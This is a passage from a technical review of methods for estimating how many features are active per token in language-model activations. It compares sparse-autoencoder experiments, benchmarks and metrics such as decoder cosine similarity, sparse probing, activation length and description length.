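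In the 50-feature toy model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11, on average over five training runs. The same was true for JumpReLU SAEs. For SAEs with 25 latents, the minimum was at 7.6. When the 50 features had to share 40 dimensions, so that their directions overlapped, the minimum was still at roughly 11. c_dec rises steeply when L0 is too low but is fairly flat for some distance above the true value, so it is better for ruling out values that are too low than values that are too high.

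In a large model, superposition would make small amounts of mixing hard to see. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions already have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017. If every latent had a component of 0.1 along one shared feature, c_dec would rise by only about 11%. Components of 0.2 would more than double c_dec, but if only a tenth of the latents shared the feature, just 1% of pairs would be affected and c_dec would rise by less than 2%. In practice many features would be mixed into many latents at once, so the total effect could be much larger.

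More fundamentally, c_dec rewards directions that are far apart, whether or not they are correct. The proof that mixing features raises c_dec assumes that the true features are perpendicular, and all these toy models use perpendicular or random directions. A language model might instead store related concepts in similar directions, like "Christmas" and "December" in Vompa's example. The correct dictionary would then have some large cosines, and an SAE that pushed those directions apart could score better than the correct one. It is not known where the minimum would fall in that case, and it can't be determined from these toy models. The metric also depends on correlations between features, since without them a low L0 causes no mixing to detect.

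### A benchmark with 16,384 features

A language model presumably has far more than fifty features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes a much larger test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The features' directions are nearly random, and the cosine between a feature and its closest neighbor averages about 0.15. Their frequencies follow a power law, from 40% of samples down to 0.05%.

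About two-thirds of the features form trees. A feature like "poodle" can be active only if its parent, "dog", is active, and features with the same parent can't be active together. Features also have weak random correlations with each other. On average, 34 features are active per sample, so the benchmark, like the fifty-feature toys, exceeds the square-root threshold (√768 ≈ 28), even before dividing that threshold by a logarithm.

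| Toy | d | Features | True L0 | √d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey and colleagues, 2022 | 256 | 512 | 5 | 16 |
| Five features | 20 | 5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Fifty features | 100 | 50 | 11 | 10 |
| Fifty features in superposition | 40 | 50 | 11 | 6.3 |
| *SynthSAEBench* | 768 | 16,384 | 34 | 28 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45, and measured recovery in two ways. The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. The *F1 score* treats each latent as a detector for the feature it most resembles. The score is 1 if the latent fires exactly when the feature is active, and lower if the latent misses some activations or fires when the feature is inactive.

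No SAE came close to perfect recovery at any L0. *Matryoshka* SAEs recovered features best, with F1 peaking at about 0.88 and MCC at 0.78, although their reconstructions were poor. These SAEs must also reconstruct the activation from just their first 128 latents, their first 512, and so on, which pushes common features into the early latents. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs had lower recovery scores, with almost identical F1 at L0 values of 20 and 25. For all types, latents at a higher L0 missed their feature less often but fired more often when it was absent.

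The best general setting was an L0 of about 25, well below the true 34. This is consistent with the earlier result because the SAEs have room for only a quarter of the features. From the benchmark's stated frequencies and tree rules, I calculate that about 25 of the first 4,096 features are active per sample, so an L0 of about 25 is what the experiment with 25 latents would lead us to expect.

Logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with the correct labels, could still read the features, with an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common ones. Each of these features had its own classifier. The formula by Li and colleagues for reading every feature correctly with one shared threshold allows only about 16 active features at this size, and twice as many were active here. So most of the SAEs' errors weren't due to a lack of information in the activation.

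Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time as Vompa's iterative SAE does, explained more of the variance than any other type but had poor MCC and F1 scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, features overlap more, and the other SAEs explained less of the variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of it but recovered the features less accurately. When directions overlap a lot, a step-by-step search seems able to find combinations that fit the activation but aren't the features that produced it.

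This makes Vompa's result for Qwen3-4B harder to interpret. The iterative SAE's advantage over TopK could mean it found more of the right features, but on the benchmark, better reconstruction from such an SAE came with worse features. Preserving a model's predictions is a more demanding test than explaining variance, so the two results don't directly conflict.

A little iteration does seem to help. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, working mostly without supervision, raised the best F1 on the benchmark from 0.88 to 0.97 and the best MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. Claude changed the encoder to make a first estimate, compute what that estimate leaves unexplained, and use the remainder to correct the estimate once. With more than three corrections, the SAE explained more variance but matched the true features less well. Claude also started with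 a high K and reduced it during training, which fits the earlier finding that approaching the right L0 from above is safer.

The remaining gap in MCC is mostly due to the SAE's width. With the true strengths supplied in place of an encoder, 4,096 decoder directions reached an MCC of only about 0.87, presumably because they still had to account for the 12,288 features without a latent. A commenter on the same post reported an F1 of 0.989 with a different method, which removed about a third of the active latents by dropping any that didn't contribute meaningfully to the reconstruction. L0 in that SAE therefore included many latents that weren't needed, even though the data fit the sparse model exactly.

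### How much depends on the choice of data

In all these experiments, the activation is an exact sum of features with no noise, plus a constant offset in the benchmark. The number of active features therefore has a definite value, which it may not have in a real model.

The benchmark also makes counting easier by giving features similar strengths. The most common features have an average strength of 5 and the rarest have an average of 4, and most vary little around their average. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strengths vary much more, every SAE's F1 score fell, because a weak feature is hard to tell apart from interference from other features. A count of active features would presumably become less reliable for the same reason.

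The benchmark's L0 of 34 follows from the chosen frequencies and tree rules, so it isn't an estimate for any real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the typical length of the activations to that in one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model that also has 768 dimensions. But length doesn't determine the number of active features. If the features are nearly perpendicular, 34 with a strength of 4.6 each give a vector about as long as 136 with a strength of 2.3 each.

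Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know the right number of features, strength of correlations or amount of hierarchy for a language model, and that real activations may have kinds of structure that nobody has thought to include. In 2022, signs that worked on toy data gave no clear answer on a real model, which suggests that these unknowns matter in practice. The improvements Claude found have run into similar trouble. On SAEs for language models, the self-correcting encoder seemed to break at the setting that had worked best on the benchmark, and with a weaker correction its effect was hard to tell from noise.

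## Attempts to infer the true number in real language models

Estimating k, the number of active features, in a real model requires an assumption that links k to something observable. Researchers have based estimates on the angles between a sparse autoencoder's latents, its scores on labeled concepts, the length of the activation, and the number of bits needed to describe it. Their estimates range from around 50 to more than 2,000, depending heavily on the assumption used.

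### Angles between latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that decoder pairwise cosine similarity (c_dec) is lowest at the right L0 in language models, as it was in their toy models.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at many values of L0, on layers 5, 12 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. For Llama, the curve of c_dec against L0 looks much like the toy curves, with a clear minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma, c_dec also rises sharply when L0 is low, but at higher L0 the curve is almost flat over a long range that includes its minimum. They therefore look for the bend just before the sharp rise, which is near an L0 of 200 in both models. On layer 12 of Gemma, the minimum itself is around 200. They put the correct L0 for that layer at 200 to 250, two to three times that of the default SAEs on Neuronpedia.

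Using the bend instead of the minimum weakens the argument a little, because the toy experiments tested the minimum. The bend is still a reasonable choice because in the toy models, too, c_dec was fairly flat for some distance above the true L0, so the bend should be close to the lowest acceptable value. But this makes 200 more like a lower limit than a central estimate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to find the minimum automatically during training. This worked very well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models, partly because the curve is so shallow that the search easily overshoots.

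The estimate also depends on the type of SAE. For JumpReLU SAEs on the same layer of Gemma, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 250 to 300. The features in Gemma can't depend on which SAE someone trains on it, so this difference gives a rough idea of the method's error. At high L0, c_dec also rose much less for JumpReLU than for BatchTopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is because JumpReLU can adjust each latent's threshold separately.

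A second measurement supports this explanation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso took the inner product of many activations with every decoder direction and plotted a histogram of the results. If latents mix many features, most activations should overlap a little with most latents, positively or negatively, and the histogram should have a wide peak around zero. For BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12, the peak was wide at an L0 of 10 and at 2,000, and much narrower at 200. At 750 it was narrower still, but the histogram also had a large hump of strong positive overlaps. They think that some latents had become cleaner at this L0 while others had started to mix features. An L0 of 750 would then be too high for some latents and too low for others, and no single L0 would be right for the whole SAE.

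Even a perfect reading of these curves would give only the best L0 for an SAE with 32,768 latents, not the number of active features in the model. In the toy model, SAEs with too few latents did best at an L0 below the true value. In Gemma, the size of this gap depends on how many rarer features the SAE leaves out. Suppose Gemma had a million features, each with a frequency inversely proportional to its rank and capped at 100%. If the 32,768 most common features contributed 200 to 250 active features per token, the full million would contribute about 280 to 360. If the rarer features were active more often than this, the total would be higher.

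The similar results for Gemma and Llama are also less convincing than they look, because the SAEs for both models had the same number of latents. If the bend depended mainly on the SAE's width, it would appear in about the same place whatever the model. Repeating the experiment at several widths would help to separate the effect of width from that of the model. A control using random vectors with the same covariance as the activations but no sparse features would also help.

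### Scores on known concepts

If latents match the model's features best at the true L0, they might also be most useful there. A common test of usefulness is *sparse probing*. The tester starts with a labeled concept, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, and picks the few latents whose average strength differs most between positive and negative examples. The tester then trains a linear classifier on only those latents. The classifier should do well if the SAE has a latent for the concept.

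In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 such tasks and tried them on the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The width of the SAE made little difference, but a higher L0 gave better classifiers, so they used the SAE with the highest L0 at each width for most of their experiments. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran the same tasks on their own SAEs, with up to 16 latents per classifier and a much wider range of L0. The scores peaked near the bend in c_dec, at an L0 of about 200. The two results are compatible, because the L0s of the Gemma Scope SAEs may not be far enough past the peak to show a decline.

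The best evidence for an L0 near 200 is probably that c_dec and sparse probing agree on it, since c_dec depends only on the decoder's geometry and sparse probing depends on human labels. But other tests give different values.

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with L0 from 20 to 1,000, and scored them on eight measures. They concluded that the best L0 depends on the task, with 50 to 150 as a compromise. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models at six values of L0 from about 50 to 820. In their *automated interpretability* test, a language model writes a description of each latent and uses it to predict which passages will activate the latent. Scores were highest at low L0 and declined gradually as L0 rose.

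Wang and colleagues also measured spurious correlation removal and RAVEL. Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting a few latents removes an unwanted cue from a classifier, such as gender from a classifier for professions. RAVEL tests whether changing some latents can alter one fact without affecting related ones, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while it still associates the city with the French language. Scores on both tended to improve as L0 rose to moderate values. On Qwen 2.5 3B, the gains in spurious correlation removal could level off at high L0.

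*Absorption* is a failure in which a latent for a general concept misses some cases because more specific latents fire instead. A latent for words starting with S might fire on 95% of them and miss the rest for no obvious reason. *SoftSAE* (2026) reports that the absorption score for TopK SAEs was 0.26 at K = 20 and 0.06 at K = 160, the highest K in that comparison.

| Test | Source | L0 values compared | Best L0 |
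|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Kantamneni and colleagues | those in Gemma Scope | the highest |
| Sparse probing | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 10 to at least 2,000 | about 200 |
| Automated interpretability | Wang and colleagues | 50–820 | low |
| Spurious correlation removal, RAVEL | Wang and colleagues | 50–820 | moderate |
| Absorption | *SoftSAE* | 20–160 | 160 |
| Compromise across eight measures | Karvonen and colleagues | 20–1,000 | 50–150 |

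At most one of these values can be the true L0 of a given layer, so most of the tests must also be measuring something else. The interpretability test favors a low L0 because latents that rarely fire are easier to describe, whether or not they match features. Sparse probing has the opposite bias if a higher L0 simply preserves more information about the activation. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary logistic regression on the raw activation, which isn't sparse, usually did better than classifiers built on SAEs, so the probing score doesn't depend only on how well latents match features.

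The labels are also a limitation, because a human concept may not correspond to a single feature. For example, the model might have separate features for capital L and lowercase l, and none for "the letter L". The L0 that is best for 113 chosen concepts, many of them fairly common, could also be wrong for the many more features without labels.

Noise in the scores makes it hard to locate any peak exactly. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six of the measures in *SAEBench* and found that a version of the sparse-probing test by Kantamneni and colleagues was the most reliable. Its results varied by only about 0.2% when Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, but retraining the SAE made a bigger difference. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs three times each, and a different SAE came first each time when classifiers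 used 16 latents, the setting behind the peak at 200. These SAEs differed in their number of nested levels rather than in L0. But if the test can't rank similar SAEs, it probably can't distinguish an L0 of 200 from one of 250 either, although it may well distinguish 200 from 20.

Spurious correlation removal did worse in Chanin's audit. When the test deleted 500 latents, its score fell during training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. For two of the four SAEs, the score also fell at the usual setting of 10 latents. A peak in this score is therefore poor evidence about the number of active features.

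### The length of the activation

Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, start from a quantity that we can measure without an SAE, the length of the activation. If x = Df and every feature direction has length 1, then

‖x‖² = Σ_i f_i² + Σ_{i≠j} f_i f_j ⟨D_i, D_j⟩

The first sum is ‖f‖², the squared length of the vector of strengths. The second sum contains the overlaps between directions and is zero if those directions are perpendicular. ‖x‖ should therefore be close to ‖f‖ when the directions are nearly perpendicular. If we also know how strong the features are, we can work out how many are active.

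Lee and colleagues prove a bound on the error. If no two directions have an inner product larger than ε in size, then

‖x‖²/(1 + ε(m − 1)) ≤ ‖f‖² ≤ ‖x‖²/(1 − ε(m − 1))

The upper limit makes sense only if ε(m − 1) is less than 1. Their SAEs for GPT-2 Small have 12,288 latents, so ε would have to be below about 0.00008. Two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.04, which is roughly 450 times too large. The most similar pair among 12,288 random directions would have an inner product of about 0.2.

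The upper limit can't apply to any overcomplete dictionary, however good, and that is the case Lee and colleagues want to cover. The limit requires ε(m − 1) to be below 1. By Donoho and Elad's argument, all m directions would then be linearly independent, which is impossible when m exceeds d.

The approximation can still be good when the bound is useless. The bound covers the worst case, in which all m features are active and all their overlaps add up. With random directions, the overlaps mostly cancel, and ‖x‖² typically differs from ‖f‖² by only about 5% at d = 768, however many features are active. The approximation fails if features that occur together also point in similar directions. For example, if 100 features are active at equal strength and each pair has an inner product of 0.04, the 9,900 cross terms add up to about four times ‖f‖², so ‖x‖² is about five times ‖f‖².

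Even an exact value of ‖f‖ isn't enough to count the active features. As Lee and colleagues show, ‖f‖² equals the number of active features if every strength is exactly 0 or 1. Otherwise, it equals that number times the average squared strength of the active features, which we don't know. Rescaling all activations by a factor of 10 would also multiply the apparent count by 100 without changing which features are active.

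Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the strengths from an SAE. Their *top-AFA* (approximate feature activation) SAE computes the strength of every latent, sorts them from strongest to weakest, and adds up their squares in that order. It keeps latents up to the point where the square root of the total is closest to the length of the activation, after subtracting a learned offset. The number of latents therefore varies by token, and researchers don't have to choose K. An extra term in the training loss, λ(‖f‖ − ‖x‖)², encourages the length of the vector of strengths, f, to match that of the activation, x.

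They trained top-AFA SAEs on three layers of GPT-2 Small, with these average L0 values:

| λ | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 2,344 | 2,384 | 2,419 |
| 1/24 | 2,132 | 2,180 | 2,196 |
| 1/32 | 2,037 | 2,067 | 2,104 |
| 1/64 | 1,110 | 1,930 | 1,973 |
| 1/128 | 315 | 1,534 | 1,579 |

Fourteen of the fifteen values are above 768, the number of dimensions, so these codes are hardly sparse. The exception, 315 on layer 6, had a normalized reconstruction error of 0.132, twice that of a TopK SAE with only 32 active latents.

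Lee and colleagues recommend λ = 1/32, a common weight for extra loss terms, and report that top-AFA had a lower error than TopK or BatchTopK on layers 6 and 8. But the errors are all tiny by this point. On layer 6, the best top-AFA SAE had an error of 0.000164, while BatchTopK had an error of 0.000165 with 1,024 active latents, half as many as top-AFA used.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that λ may just take over the role of K, and that top-AFA leads to a much higher L0 than most people consider practical. The table supports them, since L0 on layer 6 rises more than sevenfold as λ goes from 1/128 to 1/16. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method works well only with the right λ, and they do not explain why other values do worse.

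The counts are probably high because the loss doesn't penalize using many latents, and using more makes it easier to reconstruct the activation. Matching the length fixes only the sum of the squared strengths, which the encoder can spread over a few strong latents or many weak ones. So I wouldn't treat 2,000 as an estimate of the number of active features in GPT-2.

### The shortest description

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats an SAE as a code for sending activations to a receiver. The sender transmits the decoder once, then sends a list of the active latents and their strengths for each activation. By the *minimum description length* principle, the best SAE is the one that needs the fewest bits. If the features are sparse, a code that uses them should be short, so the L0 of the shortest code might be close to the true L0.

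With w latents and B bits for each strength, the code for one activation takes at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ w)

bits, because the sender needs log₂ w bits to say which latent is active. A lower L0 shortens the list, but a wider dictionary is then necessary to keep the same accuracy, which makes each entry longer. The receiver also ends up with some error, and correcting it would take more bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues don't put a price on the error. They choose a maximum error and compare only SAEs that meet it.

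They illustrate the formula with an SAE for GPT-2 that has 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. At 7 bits per strength, its code takes 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending all 768 coordinates at the same precision. For the opposite extreme, a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, they give 13,993 bits. They seem to have mistakenly multiplied the roughly 1,999 bits needed to choose an entry by the 7 bits for its strength. Adding them gives 2,006, so the SAE still has the shortest code, but by a much smaller margin. The SAE also reproduces only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes are nearly exact, so the comparison doesn't show that 65 is a good L0.

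They found a shortest code for MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with different widths and L0 values but the same reconstruction error, reduced the precision of the strengths until the error began to rise, and calculated the length of each code. The shortest code came from an SAE whose latents looked like pen strokes. Latents looked more like whole digits at lower L0 and like small fragments at higher L0. This is encouraging because strokes are a natural way to describe digits, but it doesn't tell us how many features are active in a language model.

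To see what might happen on a language model, we can use the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 SAEs. An SAE with K = 64 and 131,072 latents leaves about 37% of the variance unexplained. At the same error and 7 bits per strength, these are the approximate code lengths:

| K | Latents needed | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 49,000 | 2,900 |
| 64 | 131,000 | 1,500 |
| 32 | 525,000 | 830 |

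Each time K is halved, the code gets almost half as long, because log₂ w grows so slowly. The code length would reach a minimum only if halving K doubled the number of bits per entry, and nothing close to that happens here. If we extend the formula far beyond the SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained, the shortest code has a K of about 2 and a dictionary of more than 10^16 latents. Sending a dictionary that large would take an enormous number of bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave these bits out because the dictionary is sent only once, which is reasonable for small dictionaries but not for this one. If we included them, the best K would depend on how many activations the sender transmits, which isn't a property of the model.

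Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object on more practical grounds that this method can't be used to choose L0 for an SAE of a given width. The method compares only SAEs with nearly the same error, and changing L0 at a fixed width also changes the error. Training several SAEs of different widths to the same error is possible but takes a lot of compute, and the answer may depend on the error chosen.

The shortest code also needn't use the model's own features. Suppose two features are each active on 10% of tokens. If they are independent, recording which are active takes about 0.94 bits per token with one latent for each feature, and 0.95 with a third latent for the two together. If they occur together on 5% of tokens, adding the third latent reduces the total from 0.94 bits to 0.86. Minimum description length would then favor the combined latent, even if the model stores two separate features.

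### SAEs that vary L0 between tokens

Several newer designs let the number of active latents depend on the input. Design choices still influence this number a lot, so it isn't a direct measurement of k. *AdaptiveK* (2025) trains a linear probe to predict a text's complexity from the model's activation, then uses a fixed formula to convert the prediction into K. The formula assigns more latents to more complex texts, and would do so even if they had no more active features than simple ones. *SoftSAE* learns the number of active latents for each input, so the number depends less directly on a formula, but it still depends on the SAE's training objective.

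*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes SAEs that divide latents among tokens, giving more to tokens that are hard to reconstruct. The distribution of latents per token had two peaks. The one at the smaller number, about 10 latents, came from the marker that opens each text. A single latent should be enough for this marker, since it is always the same. So even when an SAE can use fewer latents, it may use several times as many as necessary. Such designs may help us learn which tokens have more active features than others, but not how many features are active on average.

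### Local dimension

We can also test a prediction of the sparse model without an SAE. If the same k features stay active while their strengths change slightly, and their directions are linearly independent, the activation can move in k independent directions. The number of independent directions in which data vary near a point is the *local intrinsic dimension*, so under the sparse model it should equal k.

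One common way to estimate the intrinsic dimension of activations is to compare the distances from each activation to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. In higher dimensions, volume grows faster with distance, so these two distances tend to be closer together. The second neighbor is typically about 5% farther away than the first in 20 dimensions, but only about 0.5% farther in 200.

Such estimates are usually too low when the true dimension is high, because even the nearest neighbors are far away. The 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues wanted to use would form about 3 × 10^19 pairs. If the data filled a 20-dimensional region, only about one pair in 10^20 would be closer than a tenth of the region's width, so we would probably find none. In 200 dimensions, such close pairs would be far rarer still. The "local" neighbors then come from all over the dataset, and its edges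 and curvature lower the estimate.

Two activations rarely have the same active features, so the distance between neighbors depends on which features are active as well as how strong they are. If features were only on or off, with no variation in strength, the local dimension would be zero however many were active. A low estimate of the dimension is therefore weak evidence that k is small. A high estimate would be more informative, but noise could also produce one because it can vary in all d directions.

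## How the count changes with what is counted as a feature

Some of the disagreement between these estimates comes from what counts as an active feature. L0 counts every nonzero entry in a code equally, regardless of its size or how often it is nonzero. Other equally defensible rules can give very different counts for the same activation.

### Weak activations

Suppose 200 features are active on a token, so L0 is 200. Ten of them have strength 10 and the other 190 have strength 1. If their directions are perpendicular, the ten strong features account for 1,000 of the 1,190 units of the activation's squared length, or 84%, so for many purposes the activation has about ten features.

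A *soft count* gives less weight to weak features without ignoring them:

‖f‖₁²/‖f‖₂²

The soft count is the square of the summed strengths divided by the sum of the squared strengths. In the example, this is 290²/1,190, or about 71. It equals L0 when all active features are equally strong and is lower otherwise.

Lopes (2012) proposed this measure in *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* for signals whose number of nonzero entries is unknown. Lopes objects to L0 because it is unstable. Adding a tiny amount of noise to every entry of f makes L0 jump from 200 to m, while the soft count changes smoothly. The soft count can still change a lot if the dictionary is very large. With a million features, adding 0.0001 to every inactive entry raises it from 71 to 128.

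The soft count belongs to a family of measures that Lopes (2015), in *Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*, defines with a parameter q:

s_q(f) = (‖f‖_q/‖f‖₁)^(q/(1−q))

Here ‖f‖_q is the q-th root of the sum of the strengths raised to the power q. A larger q gives less weight to weak features. For the same 200 features, the family gives these counts:

| q | Count |
|---|---|
| 0 (L0) | 200 |
| 1 (as a limit) | 131 |
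| 2 (soft count) | 71 |
| ∞ (sum of strengths divided by the largest) | 29 |

In trained SAEs the strengths can be even more uneven. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports about 21 active latents on activations that the SAE reconstructed well. The strongest latent made up about 49% of the total strength and the next about 10%. If the other 19 shared the rest equally, the soft count would be about 4. The active latents had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.29, so some of the 21 probably duplicate part of what others represent.

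A soft count still depends on where the features are taken to end and the noise to begin. Suppose that the squared strength of the jth strongest feature is proportional to j^(−1.15), the rate that roughly matched the curves for GPT-4. The soft count is then about 100 if the tail stops at 200 features, and about 370 if it stops at 1,000. It grows this much because the strengths fall so slowly that the weak features together still matter.

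One could instead delete weak latents and see whether the model's behavior changes. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Input Activations* with a Gemma Scope SAE on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using reading-comprehension questions the model had answered correctly. About 103 latents were active on the last token of a prompt. Deleting about 51 latents with the lowest average strength over the prompt left 98.4% of the answers exactly right, while deleting the 51 strongest left only 53.4%.

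This test is too lenient to show that half of L0 is dispensable. A prompt of more than a hundred words activates many more different latents than a single token does, so the latents with the lowest averages probably fired on only one or two tokens. Deleting them would leave most of the prompt unchanged. A better test would delete the weakest active latents separately on each token.

A latent's strength is also a poor guide to its importance. When Shu and colleagues ranked latents by their estimated effect on the answer rather than by strength, deleting the top 51 left only 30.6% of answers correct. Only 18% of those latents were also among the 51 strongest, so a rule that ignores weak latents could exclude some that the model relies on.

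Each latent in a JumpReLU SAE already has a threshold it must exceed to be active. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, measured how far active latents were above their thresholds in layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. On average, 22.4 latents were active at the end of a text, and 11.6% of them were within 10% of their threshold. Raising every threshold by a tenth would therefore lower the count only to about 20. The count is fairly stable in that sense, but Karne chose an SAE with a low L0, and the count omits features too weak to reach their thresholds.

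### Directions that are almost always active

SAEs learn some latents that fire on a large share of tokens, although the sparse model assumes that most features are inactive on most tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) mainly study the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, and call a latent *dense* if it fires on more than 10% of tokens.

They don't report what share of L0 comes from dense latents, but their figures imply a lower bound for the model's last layer. In that layer, 21 dense latents promote or suppress next tokens that start with a particular letter, and these make up 20% of the dense latents. The SAE therefore has about 105 dense latents, or 0.6% of its 16,384. Each fires on more than a tenth of tokens, so on average at least 10 are active per token. The default Gemma Scope SAEs have an L0 near 100, so dense latents probably contribute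 at least a tenth of it. The true share could be much larger, because some dense latents fire on far more than a tenth of tokens. Earlier layers have fewer dense latents.

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An SAE's latent activations can't be negative, so it needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Normally only one of the two should be active at a time, so a pair adds two latents to the dictionary but at most about one to L0.

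Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are an artifact of SAE training. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned very few dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as usual. This is good evidence that the activations themselves contain dense signals, but weaker evidence that each dense latent is a single feature, because many different sets of directions can span the same subspace.

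Some dense latents have a plausible purpose. A few track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, which is relevant to almost every prediction. Others affect how certain the model is about the next token. However, Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

Whether to count these signals depends on the purpose of the count. They take up room in the activation and interfere with other features, so an estimate of how much the activation holds should include them. For learning the dictionary, it may make more sense to model them separately:

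x = Df + Bg + noise

Here B contains a few directions that are active on most tokens, and g contains their strengths. Only f has to be sparse, so k would be lower than a count that includes both f and g.

A single direction can also use up nearly all of an SAE's active latents. Many language models produce *massive activations*, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates on a few tokens, often including the first token. These can put most of the variance along one direction, the first principal component. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK SAEs with K = 64 on ten models. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen 2.5 7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least partly aligned with the first principal component.

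A TopK SAE can split one direction across several latents because it has no L1 penalty on their strengths. Two latents that point 45 degrees to either side of the direction can reproduce it exactly, because their sideways parts cancel. Their strengths add up to 1.41 times the strength that one aligned latent would need, so an L1 penalty would discourage the split. Different training runs also split the direction differently. When Delisle and Tan initialized one latent along the direction for training on GPT-2, the typical number of latents sharing it fell from 65 to 1, but the reconstruction of everything else got somewhat worse.

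The same direction can distort sparsity-reconstruction curves. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance in all other directions unexplained. Someone who looked only at the total would conclude that 64 latents were more than enough. The problem is much smaller for Gemma Scope and for OpenAI's SAEs on GPT-2, where leaving out the dominant direction typically raises the unexplained fraction by only 2–5%.

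### Features with more than one dimension

If a concept isn't stored along a single direction, one active feature can require several active latents. For example, Joshua Engels and coauthors found in earlier work that weekdays are arranged in a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows similar curves and surfaces for ages, temperatures and colors in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation along the curve from Wednesday to Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the model appears to use these shapes.

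When a model represents the days of the week on a circle, an SAE can cover the circle's plane with three latents 120 degrees apart. Most points on the circle fall between two of these directions, so two latents are usually active. The SAE can instead learn seven latents, one for each day, with only one active at a time. The weekday feature therefore adds two to L0 (the number of active latents) with the three-latent solution and one with the seven-latent solution, although the model's activations are the same.

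Bhalla and colleagues describe activations as sums of such shapes, with a few shapes active at once. The ordinary sparse model is the special case where every shape is a straight line from the origin. In the general case, we could count either the active shapes or the dimensions they span. If 50 shapes were active and each spanned a plane, an SAE that used two latents per shape would have an L0 of 100.

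SAEs may use even more latents than the dimensions require. In a synthetic test with 128 dimensions and 512 latents, Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs represented the shapes most compactly with about four active latents. With fewer active latents, unrelated shapes had to share them. With many more, several redundant latents fired for each point, a problem they call *dilution*. They found that SAEs on language models also tend toward dilution, mixing latents that cover a whole shape with latents for small parts of it.

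It isn't known how much this inflates L0 overall, because that depends on how many concepts have such shapes. This could also affect estimates based on the angles between latents, since seven latents spaced evenly around a circle each have a cosine similarity of 0.62 with their neighbors.

### Differences between layers, tokens and texts

An average L0 also hides differences between inputs, some of which come from the SAE rather than the model. For example, the number of latents active on the start-of-text marker depends on the type of SAE.

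Layers differ in what the active latents represent. In Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found that the share of dense latents was stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rose in the last two layers. Early dense latents mostly tracked position and word type, while late ones were more directly related to the output. In Pythia-1.4B, the dominant direction that Delisle and Tan studied accounted for 93–94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the last layer. Two layers with the same L0 can therefore have quite different mixtures of strong, weak and dense signals.

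The count might also depend on how a text is divided into tokens, since shorter tokens could each carry fewer concepts. Karne compared 300 Serbian sentences written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. The Cyrillic versions averaged 45 tokens and the Latin ones 39.5, but this difference was unrelated to the number of active latents. Karne counted only the latents at the final token, so the counts at other tokens could still differ. The two versions did activate partly different sets of latents. If the sets were equally large, the average overlap implies that about 16% of the latents active for one version were inactive for the other.

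Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, report that activations get sparser as a task becomes harder or less familiar. On average, this happened with harder mathematics problems, extra answer choices, longer texts, and passages that contradicted what the model had learned, although individual examples were noisy. The effect was clearest in the last layer and much weaker in the middle layers, where researchers most often train SAEs.

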